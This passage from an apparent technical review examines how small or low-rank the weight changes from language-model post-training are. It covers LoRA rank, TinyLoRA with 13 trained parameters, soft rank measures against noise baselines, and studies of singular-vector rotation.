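The figure of 750 depends on the 90% threshold. When Li and colleagues required performance equal to ordinary training, the dimension varied widely and was sometimes close to the total number of weights. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) adds that the measured value also depends on the optimiser. In its experiments, keeping only a network's largest weights and training those further often took fewer trained numbers than training in a random subspace. The random-subspace method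 therefore gives a rough upper estimate, which a better choice of subspace could lower.

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to pretrained language models, with the pretrained weights as θ₀. When the task was to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, needed only 207 trained numbers to reach 90% of its full fine-tuning score. BERT-Base, which is smaller and was pretrained less extensively, needed 1,608. Some of the trained numbers scaled whole layers, which let training concentrate on the layers that mattered most. Without layer scaling, RoBERTa-Large needed 322.

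The number of trained values needed to learn a task also fell steadily as pretraining went on. Aghajanyan and colleagues suggest that pretraining builds a framework in which a short description is enough to specify a new task. On this view, the 207 numbers describe how to turn RoBERTa into a paraphrase detector, and would be useless without RoBERTa.

The threshold is 90% of the final score, which is easier to reach than 90% of the improvement. If guessing gives 50% accuracy and full training gives 90%, a model passes at 81%, when it has made 78% of the improvement. The difference matters more when the model is already good before this training, as many modern chat models are.

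### When low ranks run out of room

Thinking Machines looked for the conditions under which LoRA matches full fine-tuning. The team trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction-following and reasoning data, varying the rank from 1 to 512 and trying a range of learning rates for each setting. In supervised training, high-rank adapters learned as quickly as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept pace at first, then learned more slowly. This slowdown tended to come later at higher ranks.

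Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the MLP matrices alone, even with about the same number of trainable values (0.25 billion and 0.24 billion). Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help. A small adapter can therefore do poorly because of its placement or training settings, not only because it has too few trainable values.

Baseten (2025), a company that sells AI infrastructure, saw a similar limit when it trained a model to write clinical notes. Ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while ranks 8 and above did not.

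In reinforcement learning on mathematics, by contrast, even rank 1 matched the performance of full fine-tuning. The main tests used the Llama 3.1 8B base model because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves performance on mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. Larger runs with Qwen3-8B-Base gave similar results. With either method, the model began to check its work and go back over earlier steps.

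Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reproduced the rank-1 result with SmolLM3-3B. Over 500 training steps on mathematics problems, the adapter's average reward followed the same curve as that of full fine-tuning. The test used one model and compared only rewards during training, so it does not show whether the two versions would do equally well on new problems or after a longer run.

### How many bits training can teach

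Thinking Machines explains the difference by counting information. In supervised training, the model must predict every token of an example answer. Its loss when it first sees the data gives an upper limit on the information needed to memorise that data, typically around one bit per token.

In common reinforcement learning methods, the update from one answer is

(gradient of the answer's log-probability) × advantage

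where the advantage is a single number that measures how much better the answer scored than expected. The model wrote the answer itself, so the gradient contains no information about which answers are right. All of that information comes through the advantage. If the reward only marks an answer as right or wrong, each answer can teach at most one bit.

A preference label has the same limit, because it records only which of two answers is better. If the model already predicts the label with 90% confidence, the label provides 0.47 bits on average. For comparison, earlier research found that a network can store about two bits per weight after long training on synthetic facts.

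| Source or store | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 preference labels | 1 bit each | at most 100,000 |
| Reinforcement learning on MATH, a set of competition problems | 10,000 problems × 32 answers | at most 320,000 |
| Reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model | 5.3 million answers | at most 5.3 million |
| 100,000 example answers of 500 tokens | about 1 bit per token | about 50 million |
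| Capacity of a rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B | 3 million numbers × 2 bits | about 6 million |

By this estimate, a rank-1 adapter can store nearly 19 times as much as a model could learn from the MATH run, but only about an eighth of what the example answers contain. Baseten's result also roughly fits the estimate. Its 30,000 answers had about 1,000 tokens each, or some 30 million bits in total. On a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-4 adapter could store about 24 million bits and a rank-8 adapter about 48 million. This close agreement is probably partly luck, because the estimates are rough and capacity depends on the model. By the same count, the adapter trained on 161 plain answers would be well within its capacity.

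Models often learn less than the maximum from training. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, gave Llama 3.1 8B mathematics problems that it solved about 3% of the time. At that rate, the reward for an answer provides at most 0.19 bits of information on average. In 90% of the groups of four answers to the same problem, all four received the same reward, so the model could learn nothing from them.

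The argument has two gaps. First, the limit for a preference label does not cover the answers that come with it. In DPO, other models often wrote those answers, so training can also pick up their wording. Second, the number of bits limits how much training learns about the reward but does little to limit how far the weights move, since one bit is enough to choose between two completely different models.

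### Thirteen trained numbers

If reinforcement learning needs so little capacity, 3 million numbers may be far more than necessary. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested this with a method called TinyLoRA. It takes the r strongest singular directions of each weight matrix W, with r = 2 in the main experiments, and changes only how the matrix combines them:

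ΔW = UΣRVᵀ, where R = z₁P₁ + … + z_kP_k

The columns of V and U are the input and output directions, and Σ contains their singular values. The P's are fixed random r by r matrices, and training adjusts only the z's. Many weight matrices can share the same z's, so the whole model can have as few as one trained number.

For example, suppose a matrix has singular values of 10 and 6, and an input has components 3 and 1 along the corresponding input directions. The original matrix gives outputs of 30 and 6 along the corresponding output directions. Let P₁ have rows (1, 2) and (0, −1), and suppose training gives z₁ the value 0.1. R then turns (3, 1) into (0.5, −0.1), and the singular values scale this to (5, −0.6). Adding these to the original outputs gives 35 and 5.4.

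In this update, the P's are random and the other fixed parts come from the model's own weights. None of them depends on the mathematics training data, so they do not already contain the solution.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They report that accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained numbers, which take up 26 bytes, and to 95% with 120. They also trained models on harder problems and tested them on six sets of mathematics questions:

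| Model | Trained numbers | Average score | Share of full training's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0 | 32.7 | – |
| | 16 | 37.1 | 29% |
| | 252 | 45.0 | 80% |
| | all 3.1 billion | 48.0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 40.3 | – |
| | 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| | 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| | all 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 100% |

The smaller model needed more numbers to get a similar share of the gain, in line with what Aghajanyan and colleagues had found. Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

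Supervised training on example solutions did much worse. It reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues argue that example solutions don't show which of their features matter, so the model has to store irrelevant details too. With rewards, irrelevant differences between answers average out.

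The size of the gain on GSM8K is uncertain. The paper's text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, but one of its tables gives 88.2% for that model and 76.0% for the 3B model. If 88.2% is right, training 13 numbers added about 3 or 4 points instead of 15. Full training reached 91.7% in that table, so the untrained model would already exceed 90% of the fully trained score, and the task's intrinsic dimension would be zero by Li and colleagues' definition. The gains on harder tests are larger. On MATH-500, for example, training 13 numbers raised the score from 64.6% to 74.6%. However, the scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from another study, so differences in testing could account for part of these gains.

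### Testing tiny updates on other models and tasks

Kulkarni and colleagues tested TinyLoRA on ten models from four families, using a simpler scheme in which all the weight matrices share the same numbers. They trained up to four numbers by reinforcement learning and also by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores of the values tried so far to choose the next ones.

The results depended heavily on the model. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, training four numbers raised the MATH-500 score by 6.9 points with reinforcement learning and 10.3 with Bayesian optimisation. On Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B, reinforcement learning on up to four numbers changed scores by at most 1.9 points. An ordinary rank-32 adapter improved Llama and Mistral by about 19 points on GSM8K, so both models could learn the task, but apparently not within such a small random subspace.

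Much of even Qwen's improvement may come from making the model choose its most likely tokens more consistently. The scores come from answers sampled at random according to the model's token probabilities. The untrained base model scored 43.5% this way, but 64.0% when it always chose the most likely token. Training four numbers raised the sampled score to about 54%, still well below 64.0%. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained and tested with the most likely token throughout, four numbers added only 2.4 points. Lowering the sampling temperature, which is a single number, also makes the model choose its most likely tokens more often.

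Kulkarni and colleagues found little improvement in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the 13-number experiment. Training up to four numbers changed its sampled scores by at most 1.2 points, and training an adapter with 81 million numbers raised its MATH-500 score by only 2.9 points. This adds to the doubt about the larger gains that Morris and colleagues reported. But Kulkarni and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, while Morris and colleagues allowed at least three times as many, so any benefit from longer reasoning would have been hard to detect.

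Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended TinyLoRA to programming, general-knowledge questions and database queries, as well as mathematics. They first trained an ordinary adapter by reinforcement learning, then trained a much smaller TinyLoRA student to imitate it. The student generated its own answers, and the teacher gave feedback on every token. The students kept 84% to 97% of the teachers' accuracy, but that accuracy includes what the model could do before training.

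In mathematics, this method gave higher rewards than training the tiny adapter directly with reinforcement learning. Feedback on every token contains far more information than one reward per answer, so a rich training signal does not always need a large adapter. Supervised training may have failed with 13 numbers partly because the example solutions differed from what the model would have written itself.

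Zhu and colleagues needed small updates in order to prove that the models had learned something general. If they sample many answers per problem, their result is approximately

true accuracy ≥ training accuracy − √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

where C is the size of the update in bits, m is the number of training problems, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With 10,000 problems and δ = 0.05, a 26-byte update has a C of 208, and the term subtracted is about 9 percentage points. For 3 million numbers of 16 bits each, it exceeds 4,000 points, and the bound says nothing. An update of 26 bytes is too small to store the answers to thousands of problems, so if it raises accuracy on all of them, it must have changed something that the problems share.

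### Style and reasoning

In the experiments on mathematics, training 13 numbers improved a model's scores on competition problems, so a small update is not a reliable sign that the behaviour it changes is superficial. This applies to stylistic habits that a few hundred examples or a small adapter can remove.

Token comparisons suggest the same conclusion. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared three Qwen base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Given the same preceding text, the top-ranked token differed between the base and trained versions at only about 1% to 4% of positions. The trained model's top token was nearly always among the base model's top five. In the earlier comparison of Llama-2-7B with its chat version, the top token differed at 22% of positions. The models and texts were different, but by this measure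 training for mathematics changed less than turning a base model into an assistant.

Akgül and colleagues also let the base model write and replaced its token wherever the trained model disagreed. This necessarily reproduced the trained model's accuracy, because correcting every disagreement produces the trained model's own answer. In a more informative test, they replaced tokens only where the base model was uncertain, which affected 1.2% to 8.3% of positions. This matched the trained model in one comparison, came close in another and gave substantial improvements in the other two. Random replacements did not help. A few choices at uncertain points can therefore decide whether a solution succeeds.

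They call the whole correction low-dimensional because a rank-32 adapter trained on 100 problems could reproduce it with 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the base model. In a seven-billion-parameter model, 0.27% is still about 19 million parameters, so this is weaker evidence than the TinyLoRA results.

This kind of reasoning training may itself be partly a change of style. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge to solve the problems and may only need to learn to write longer answers. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* reports that trained steering vectors alone can match full reinforcement learning on standard mathematics tests, and concludes that training amplifies skills the model already has. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found that the steering vector in the last layer mainly affected the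 first token of an answer, making words such as "To" and "Step" more likely. An opening like "Step" can lead the model to work through a problem it would otherwise have guessed at, even though the opening looks like a matter of style.

The size of the update needed to teach a behaviour seems to depend more on how close the model already is to that behaviour than on whether it counts as style or reasoning. Some stylistic changes need a lot of information. Paech and colleagues used adapters of rank 256 to remove thousands of overused words and names. New facts can also need a lot. A hundred random seven-digit numbers contain about 2,300 bits, eleven times what 13 trained 16-bit numbers can hold under any training method.

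### Small updates and ordinary training

All these experiments limit training in advance and test whether it still succeeds. They show that a small update can be enough, but not that ordinary training makes a small one. In the problem where three weights had to sum to 6, training along the random column moved them from (1, 0, 2) to (2, −1, 5). Ordinary gradient descent on the squared error would raise all three weights equally and reach (2, 1, 3). Both solutions are correct, but knowing the first would help little in predicting the second.

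Many different settings of a large network's weights can reach the same score, and unrestricted training can also make many changes that hardly affect the score. Matching scores therefore don't show that two methods changed the weights in similar ways. Researchers have to measure the weight changes directly to find out how many directions full post-training uses.

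## What full post-training does to the weights

Training that can change every weight could still make a low-rank update, but published measurements seem to conflict on whether it does. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in four models given preference training or reinforcement learning, the average rank of the weight updates was 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that models given only the strongest direction of each reinforcement learning update were on average about 99% as accurate on reasoning tests as the fully trained ones.

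Both results can be true of the same matrix, because an update can use thousands of directions while a few are much stronger than the rest. Whether the update looks high-rank or low-rank depends on how heavily a measure counts the strong directions.

### A small change to nearly every matrix

Post-training usually changes all of a model's matrices, but not by much. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared base models with their released chat versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, all 291 blocks of weights changed, and the Frobenius norm of the update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) was on average 4.5% of that of the original weights. The figure was 0.6% for version 0.3 of Mistral's model and 15.6% for Llama-3.2-1B. The paper links larger updates to heavier preference training, but the smallest models also tended to change most, and the developers'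 training recipes differ in many other ways.

These updates have nearly full rank in the strict sense. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) found that every MLP update in the chat versions of Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B had full rank. Most attention updates fell slightly short, though the update to one of Mistral's query matrices was 1,788 short of the maximum rank of 4,096. Full rank is a weak finding, however, because a matrix loses rank only if some of its rows are exact linear combinations of others, and even a tiny random change breaks that relation.

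An update can have full rank even when most of its entries are zero. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with nonzero entries all along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else has rank 4,096, although each row contains 4,095 zeros. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 68.5% to 96% of weights did not change in the models they studied.

### Soft measures of rank

Soft measures take the sizes of the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … into account. Three common ones are:

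- **Threshold count:** the number of singular values that are at least a set fraction of the largest, such as 1%.
- **Effective rank:** exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values. It is higher the more equal the values are.
- **Stable rank:** (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁², the total squared size of the matrix divided by the squared size of its strongest direction.

Suppose a 100 by 100 update has one singular value of 20, four of 10, forty-five of 4 and fifty of 1. The threshold is 1% of 20, or 0.2, so all 100 values count. For the effective rank, the values add up to 290, so the shares qᵢ are 20/290, 10/290, 4/290 and 1/290. The sum −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ is then 4.285, which gives an effective rank of e^4.285, or about 73. The squares add up to 400 + 400 + 720 + 50 = 1,570, and dividing by the largest square, 400, gives a stable rank of about 3.9.

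| Measure | This update | Random 100 by 100 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 100 | about 99 |
| Effective rank | 73 | about 80 |
| Stable rank | 3.9 | about 25 |

The last column is the noise baseline, the value that each measure takes on a matrix of random numbers with the same shape. Without it, one might read an effective rank of 73 as a sign that the update is somewhat concentrated, although most of the shortfall from 100 also occurs in pure noise. The stable rank of 3.9, by contrast, is less than a sixth of the noise value. For a random matrix with m rows and n columns, the stable rank is close to

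mn / (√m + √n)²

which is a quarter of the full rank if the matrix is square and more if it is not.

The threshold is also arbitrary. Raising it from 1% to 10% of the largest value reduces the count from 100 to 50.

### Two small models against noise

Altaf applied these measures to new fine-tunes of two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, with all the attention and MLP weights trainable. The supervised fine-tuning used 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. For the noise baseline, Altaf subtracted one random initialisation of the same model from another. The table gives averages over the Qwen model's 168 attention and MLP matrices, with each rank as a percentage of the maximum. The last column shows the share of the update's total squared size that lies in its strongest direction.

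| Matrix | Threshold count | Effective rank | Stable rank | Strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update from instructions | 97.3% | 81.6% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Update from Wikipedia text | 97.2% | 81.0% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Update from Python code | 97.5% | 81.7% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Update from scrambled text | 94.1% | 74.5% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| Update from DPO | 96.6% | 81.0% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Update from DPO, half the labels swapped | 96.7% | 81.1% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
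| Original weights | 97.6% | 84.6% | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| Noise | 99.6% | 92.8% | 43.6% | 0.6% |

By the threshold count, the update from instructions is only 2% below noise. By effective rank it is 12% below, and by stable rank 78% below. Altaf at first looked only at the count and concluded that fine-tuning resembled noise. With a threshold of 10% instead of 1%, the update would have been 18% below noise by the same count.

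The update is concentrated but not low-rank. The strongest direction holds 4.2% of the update's squared size, seven times the share it would have in noise. For the query matrices, which are 896 by 896, a stable rank of 3.2% corresponds to about 29 directions. Updates to SmolLM2 were more concentrated, with a stable rank of 2.5% after instruction training.

Being more concentrated than noise is also a weak test, because the original weights pass it too, as a result of their own training. The updates are more concentrated than the original weights on average, but not in every type of matrix.

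### Controls without alignment content

In Qwen and SmolLM2, instruction training does not produce a weight update whose stable rank sets it apart from updates produced by ordinary text. On Qwen, Altaf compared it with training on the same number of tokens of Wikipedia text and Python code, and the three stable ranks differ by less than half a percentage point. On SmolLM2 the stable ranks differ more, but instruction training, at 2.5%, falls between Wikipedia at 2.0% and code at 3.4%.

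The number of training steps also affects the stable rank. The code files were long, so the model took fewer optimisation steps to get through the same number of tokens. Training on code for as many steps as on instructions raised the stable rank on Qwen from 9.4% to 11.4%. No single comparison can match both tokens and steps, but instruction training does not look unusual whichever is matched.

Altaf tested preference training with a similar control. One DPO run used 10,000 pairs of answers, and another used the same pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of them, which left no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the properly trained model favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and the control 51%, which is about chance. Yet the two updates had the same size and almost the same stable rank, so hardly any of the concentration came from learning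 the preferences. Altaf tested only one model, though, and it learned the preferences only modestly, so stronger training might produce a clearer difference between the updates.

Scrambled text gave the most concentrated updates. Altaf shuffled the words within each of the Wikipedia articles, which leaves little to learn beyond how often words occur. On SmolLM2, a single direction held 21% of the resulting update's squared size. This is possibly because the update mainly makes common words more likely, but the strongest directions of the instruction and code updates also lined up with word frequency in late layers. Though still unexplained, the result shows that a concentrated update can come from learning almost nothing useful.

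An update's directions depend more on the training data than its shape does. Altaf compared the 16 strongest output directions of pairs of updates, using an overlap that is 1 for identical subspaces. On SmolLM2, two runs on the same kind of data overlapped by 0.34 to 0.51, runs on different kinds of data by 0.12 to 0.13, and random subspaces by 0.02. So the data largely determines which directions an update uses, though some directions recur whatever the data. The overlap cannot be used to distinguish real preferences from swapped ones, because reversing an update leaves its subspace unchanged. The cosine similarity between whole updates does depend on sign, and it was 0.084 between two proper DPO runs and 0.001 between one of those runs and the control.

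### Released models and rounding

Altaf then measured thirteen released pairs of models with up to eight billion weights. These included base models and their chat versions, separate stages of post-training, and models specialised in code or mathematics. Their threshold counts were 91% to 99% of full rank, but their stable ranks were 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. The table shows some of the pairs.

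| Update | Size relative to original weights | Threshold count | Stable rank | Stable rank of noise | Entries exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base to chat | 8.4% | 98.0% | 8.2% | 37.3% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base to chat | 7.8% | 99.0% | 28.0% | 43.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to chat | 1.2% | 96.9% | 5.1% | 43.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to mathematics model | 156% | 99.0% | 20.0% | 43.2% | 0.1% |
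| OLMo 2 1B, supervised stage | 9.8% | 93.9% | 8.0% | 33.6% | 0.0% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO stage | 0.4% | 90.8% | 1.2% | 33.6% | 38.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning stage | 0.3% | 92.2% | 1.3% | 33.6% | 51.6% |

In OLMo 2, nearly all of the change came from supervised fine-tuning. Rounding makes the rows for the two later stages, DPO and reinforcement learning, hard to interpret, although their changes look extremely concentrated. Developers usually store weights in a format called bf16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. The next number it can store above 1 is about 1.008, so a smaller change to a weight of 1 may disappear. Changes that remain are rounded, which adds a little noise and can inflate the threshold count. Only 13% of directions in the DPO stage and 3% in the reinforcement learning stage were stronger than anything Altaf's simulated rounding could produce.

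Rounding also helps explain the unchanged weights that Mukherjee and colleagues found. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate so that more changes would be large enough to store, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They attribute only part of the pattern to rounding. Five reinforcement learning runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer's query matrix, the overlap was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. Training therefore makes its larger changes in similar places each time, and rounding hides many of the smaller ones elsewhere.

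The difference between two models' weights can have a plausible stable rank even when the models are unrelated. The supervised version of OLMo 2 1B was evidently trained from a separately published checkpoint, since their weights had a cosine similarity of 0.995. Its similarity to the main release of the base model was 0.00, so it did not descend from that release. Yet its difference from the main release had a stable rank of 7.7%, almost the same as the 8.0% of the real update.

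### An unchanged effective rank as evidence of superficiality

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that post-training mainly selects among abilities the base model already has, which might suggest that it makes only a small or simple change to the weights. In *Timber* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues looked for such a change in the weights W rather than in the update ΔW. They found that Llama and Qwen base models had nearly the same effective ranks as their chat versions. One attention matrix in Qwen3-14B, for example, had an effective rank of 935 before and after post-training. They concluded that post-training largely preserves the directions the weights use, and that this supports the view of post-training as superficial.

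Altaf reproduced the measurement on two of their model pairs but found that the measurement could not support the conclusion. Adding a matrix ΔW to W changes each singular value of W by at most the largest singular value of ΔW, so a small update usually leaves the large ones almost unchanged. On seven pairs of base and chat models, neither the real update nor a random one of the same size changed the effective rank of the weights by more than 0.5%. The real updates changed it 1.6 to 3.8 times less than the random ones, which suggests some structure, but this is visible only in comparison with the random updates.

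A random update can preserve the effective rank while destroying the model's abilities. Altaf tested this with Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Model | Change in effective rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 59.5% |
| Base model plus random update | 0.50% | 4.1% |
| Base model plus random directions with the real update's singular values | 0.48% | 5.8% |
| Chat model | 0.13% | 64.5% |

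Another random draw gave 4.8%. The update in the third row has exactly the same rank as the real one by every measure, so the real update is useful because of its directions, not how its size is spread over them. The comparison between the base and chat models is less clean because each received its own prompt format, but this doesn't affect the drop from 59.5% to about 5%, where the prompt was the same. The experiment covers one small model and one test, and it shows only that an unchanged effective rank can't settle whether post-training is deep.

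A simpler objection to the inference about directions is that effective rank depends only on the singular values, so it stays the same no matter how far the singular vectors rotate. For example, a matrix that triples its first input and leaves the second unchanged has the same effective rank as one that triples the second and leaves the first unchanged.

Wu and colleagues also used effective rank to edit chat models. They kept the strongest directions of ΔW, up to its effective rank, and shrank the rest, expecting this to restore some of the base model's variety. Average scores rose by 0.2 to 1.7 points across seven models. Qwen3-0.6B gained most on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where its accuracy rose from 23.7% to 28.8%.

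In Altaf's tests on the same model, the edit left 98.9% of the update's squared size untouched and had no measurable effect. Accuracy stayed at 62.3% on GSM8K and rose by 0.9 points on GPQA-Diamond, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 4.0. Multiplying the whole update by about 0.75 raised the GSM8K score to 65.8%, which suggests that any benefit on that test comes from shrinking the update and not from the choice of directions. But the same scaling seemed to lower accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. Altaf used a different prompt and shorter answers than Wu and colleagues, so the results do not rule out a small gain in their setting.

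### One amplified direction

Cai and colleagues avoid the problem of interpreting a rank by testing what part of the update does. They scaled the rank-1 piece σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ of each update up to the size of the whole update, then added only that piece to the base model. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), a follow-up, gives the scaling factor as the ratio of the two Frobenius norms, which equals the square root of the stable rank. The strongest direction would roughly double in the example with a stable rank of 3.9, and would become five times as strong with a stable rank of 25.

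The experiment shows that the strongest direction can substitute for the full update when amplified. It does not show that the weaker directions did nothing, and several of them also improved reasoning substantially when Cai and colleagues added them one at a time. The 99% figure is a ratio of final accuracies, so, like the 90% threshold for intrinsic dimension, it includes what the base model could already do.

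Models that had undergone supervised fine-tuning or distillation needed many more directions to recover their gains. Their updates were also 10 to 100 times larger, so the contrast may reflect the amount of change as well as the training method. Comparing each direction with others from the same update is a useful control, but it doesn't show how well a random direction of the same size would do. A random update can severely damage a model, which suggests that a random direction would do badly, though nobody seems to have tested this for updates as small as those from reinforcement learning. The result and the success of rank-1 LoRA together make it plausible that reinforcement learning needs only a few directions, even when it changes the weights along many.

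### Rotation of existing directions

Several studies describe post-training as a rotation. In the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix, W = UΣVᵀ, training could change the connection strengths in Σ, rotate the input directions in V and the output directions in U, or do both.

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, found that the singular values stay nearly constant. They trained models on a card game in which jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, then tested them with the values 11, 12 and 13. Accuracy under the new rule peaked early in supervised fine-tuning and then fell, and later reinforcement learning recovered part of the lost accuracy. These changes coincided with rotations of the singular vectors. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) also found that the singular values barely changed, and that supervised fine-tuning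 and reinforcement learning rotated the vectors in much the same way.

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, go further and propose a formula for the whole change:

W_post ≈ (UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ

Full post-training rescales all the singular values by a single number α and turns the input and output directions by the same rotation Q. In a small Qwen mathematics model, replacing the chat version's singular values with rescaled ones from the base model left accuracy on GSM8K at about 85%. Undoing the rotation on only one side of the attention matrices reduced accuracy to zero, and restoring a matching rotation brought it back to 84.5%. He and Cao conclude that the shared rotation encodes the meaning learned in post-training.

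However, much of this pattern would appear after any small change. For example, adding 0.01 to the upper right entry of the matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 9.9) barely moves the singular values, from 10 and 9.9 to 10.0003 and 9.8998. But it turns the input directions by 2.87 degrees and the output directions by 2.84 degrees. When two singular values are close together, a tiny change turns their singular vectors a long way and, to a first approximation, turns the input and output vectors together. Large weight matrices have many such close values. Restoring the old vectors on only one side then mismatches inputs and outputs, so it would probably also ruin a model that had received a small random update.

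He and Cao's main comparisons do not test this possibility. They contrast post-training with the change from Qwen2.5-1.5B to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a specialised model made by training the former on far more data, and find no such regularity in that change. But Altaf measured this change at 156% of the size of the original weights, so the comparison is weak evidence about small updates. A random update of the same size as the post-training update would be a better control.

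Zhu and colleagues find that reinforcement learning preserves the singular values better than supervised fine-tuning and rotates the main directions less. They don't compare this result with noise either, and the difference could come largely from the size of the update, since their theory limits both kinds of change in proportion to it. They do compare the location of the changes with chance, and find that reinforcement learning changed the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions less often than chance would predict. When they scrambled the directions in some layers without changing what the model computes, the overlap between the changes in separate runs fell to chance in those layers. This is good evidence that the structure of the pretrained weights affects which weights training changes.

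Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, tested which part of the change matters. They wrote each update in the coordinates of the original matrix,

P = UᵀΔWV

where the diagonal entries of P change the strengths of existing connections and the other entries connect inputs to different outputs. If W is not square, part of the update can also lie outside these coordinates. Removing the diagonal part left the average score on five mathematics tests within 4.3 points of the full model's in 24 of 25 cases. The exception was a small model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1, which lost 20.3 points. It kept changing its mind without reaching an answer, and wrote "Wait" 172 times per answer instead of 46.

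In most cases the diagonal part was at most about 1% of the update's squared size, so removing it was unlikely to do much harm. Qi and colleagues checked this by removing random parts of the same size. The comparison was informative in only two cases, which gave opposite results. In one, removing the diagonal part lowered the score by 4.3 points and removing a random part lowered it by 15.2. In the other, DeepSeek-R1, removing the diagonal part did more harm. The experiments support the claim that post-training rarely needs to change the singular values, but they are weaker evidence that it specifically avoids changing them.

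Their comparison of successive training stages has a more complete noise baseline. Updates from reinforcement learning were nearly perpendicular to those from the supervised stage before it, as random updates in so many dimensions would be. But in nine of twelve cases, the similarity differed from chance by more than noise would explain. It was weakly positive in three of these and negative in the other six, where reinforcement learning had slightly reversed the earlier rotation. The reversals fit the partial recovery that Jin and colleagues observed, but they are small and do not occur in every model.

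Restricting rotation during training provides the most practical evidence that it matters. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) penalises changes to the strongest directions of the pretrained weights. Llama and Qwen models trained this way on mathematics kept more of their performance on other tasks than with standard fine-tuning. The penalty may also shrink the overall update, so isolating the effect of rotation would require comparing these models with ones whose standard updates are scaled down to the same size.

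## Explanations for the small number of dimensions

The cases differ in what researchers counted and what they compared the count with. The table also shows which of the sufficiency, necessity and completeness tests each case passed.

| Case | Measure | Dimensions | Test passed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overused phrases, Paech and colleagues | weight rank | up to 256 per matrix | sufficient | DPO on the same examples |
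| "Not X, but Y" in Italian, Boggia | weight rank | up to 32 per matrix, scaled by one number | sufficient | unmodified model |
| Base model to assistant, LessWrong experiment | trained parameters | 92,160 | sufficient in short conversations | official chat model |
| Character, Lu and colleagues | activation subspace | 4 to 19 for 70% of the variance between roles | one axis sufficient to shift the assistant character | unsteered model |
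| Refusal of harmful requests, Arditi and colleagues | activation subspace | 1 | sufficient and necessary | unmodified model |
| Refusal in general contexts, Wang, Miehling and colleagues | activation subspace | more than 5 | sufficient | check that the text stays coherent |
| Emergent misalignment, Nadaf | activation subspace | up to 4 at each of 3 layers | sufficient; necessary during training, much less so afterwards | random subspaces |
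| Paraphrase detection, Aghajanyan and colleagues | trained parameters | 207 | sufficient for 90% of the full score | full fine-tuning |
| Mathematics, Morris and colleagues | trained parameters | 13 | sufficient for about two-thirds of the gain | full training |
| Reasoning, Cai and colleagues | weight rank | 1 per matrix, amplified | sufficient | other directions of the same update |
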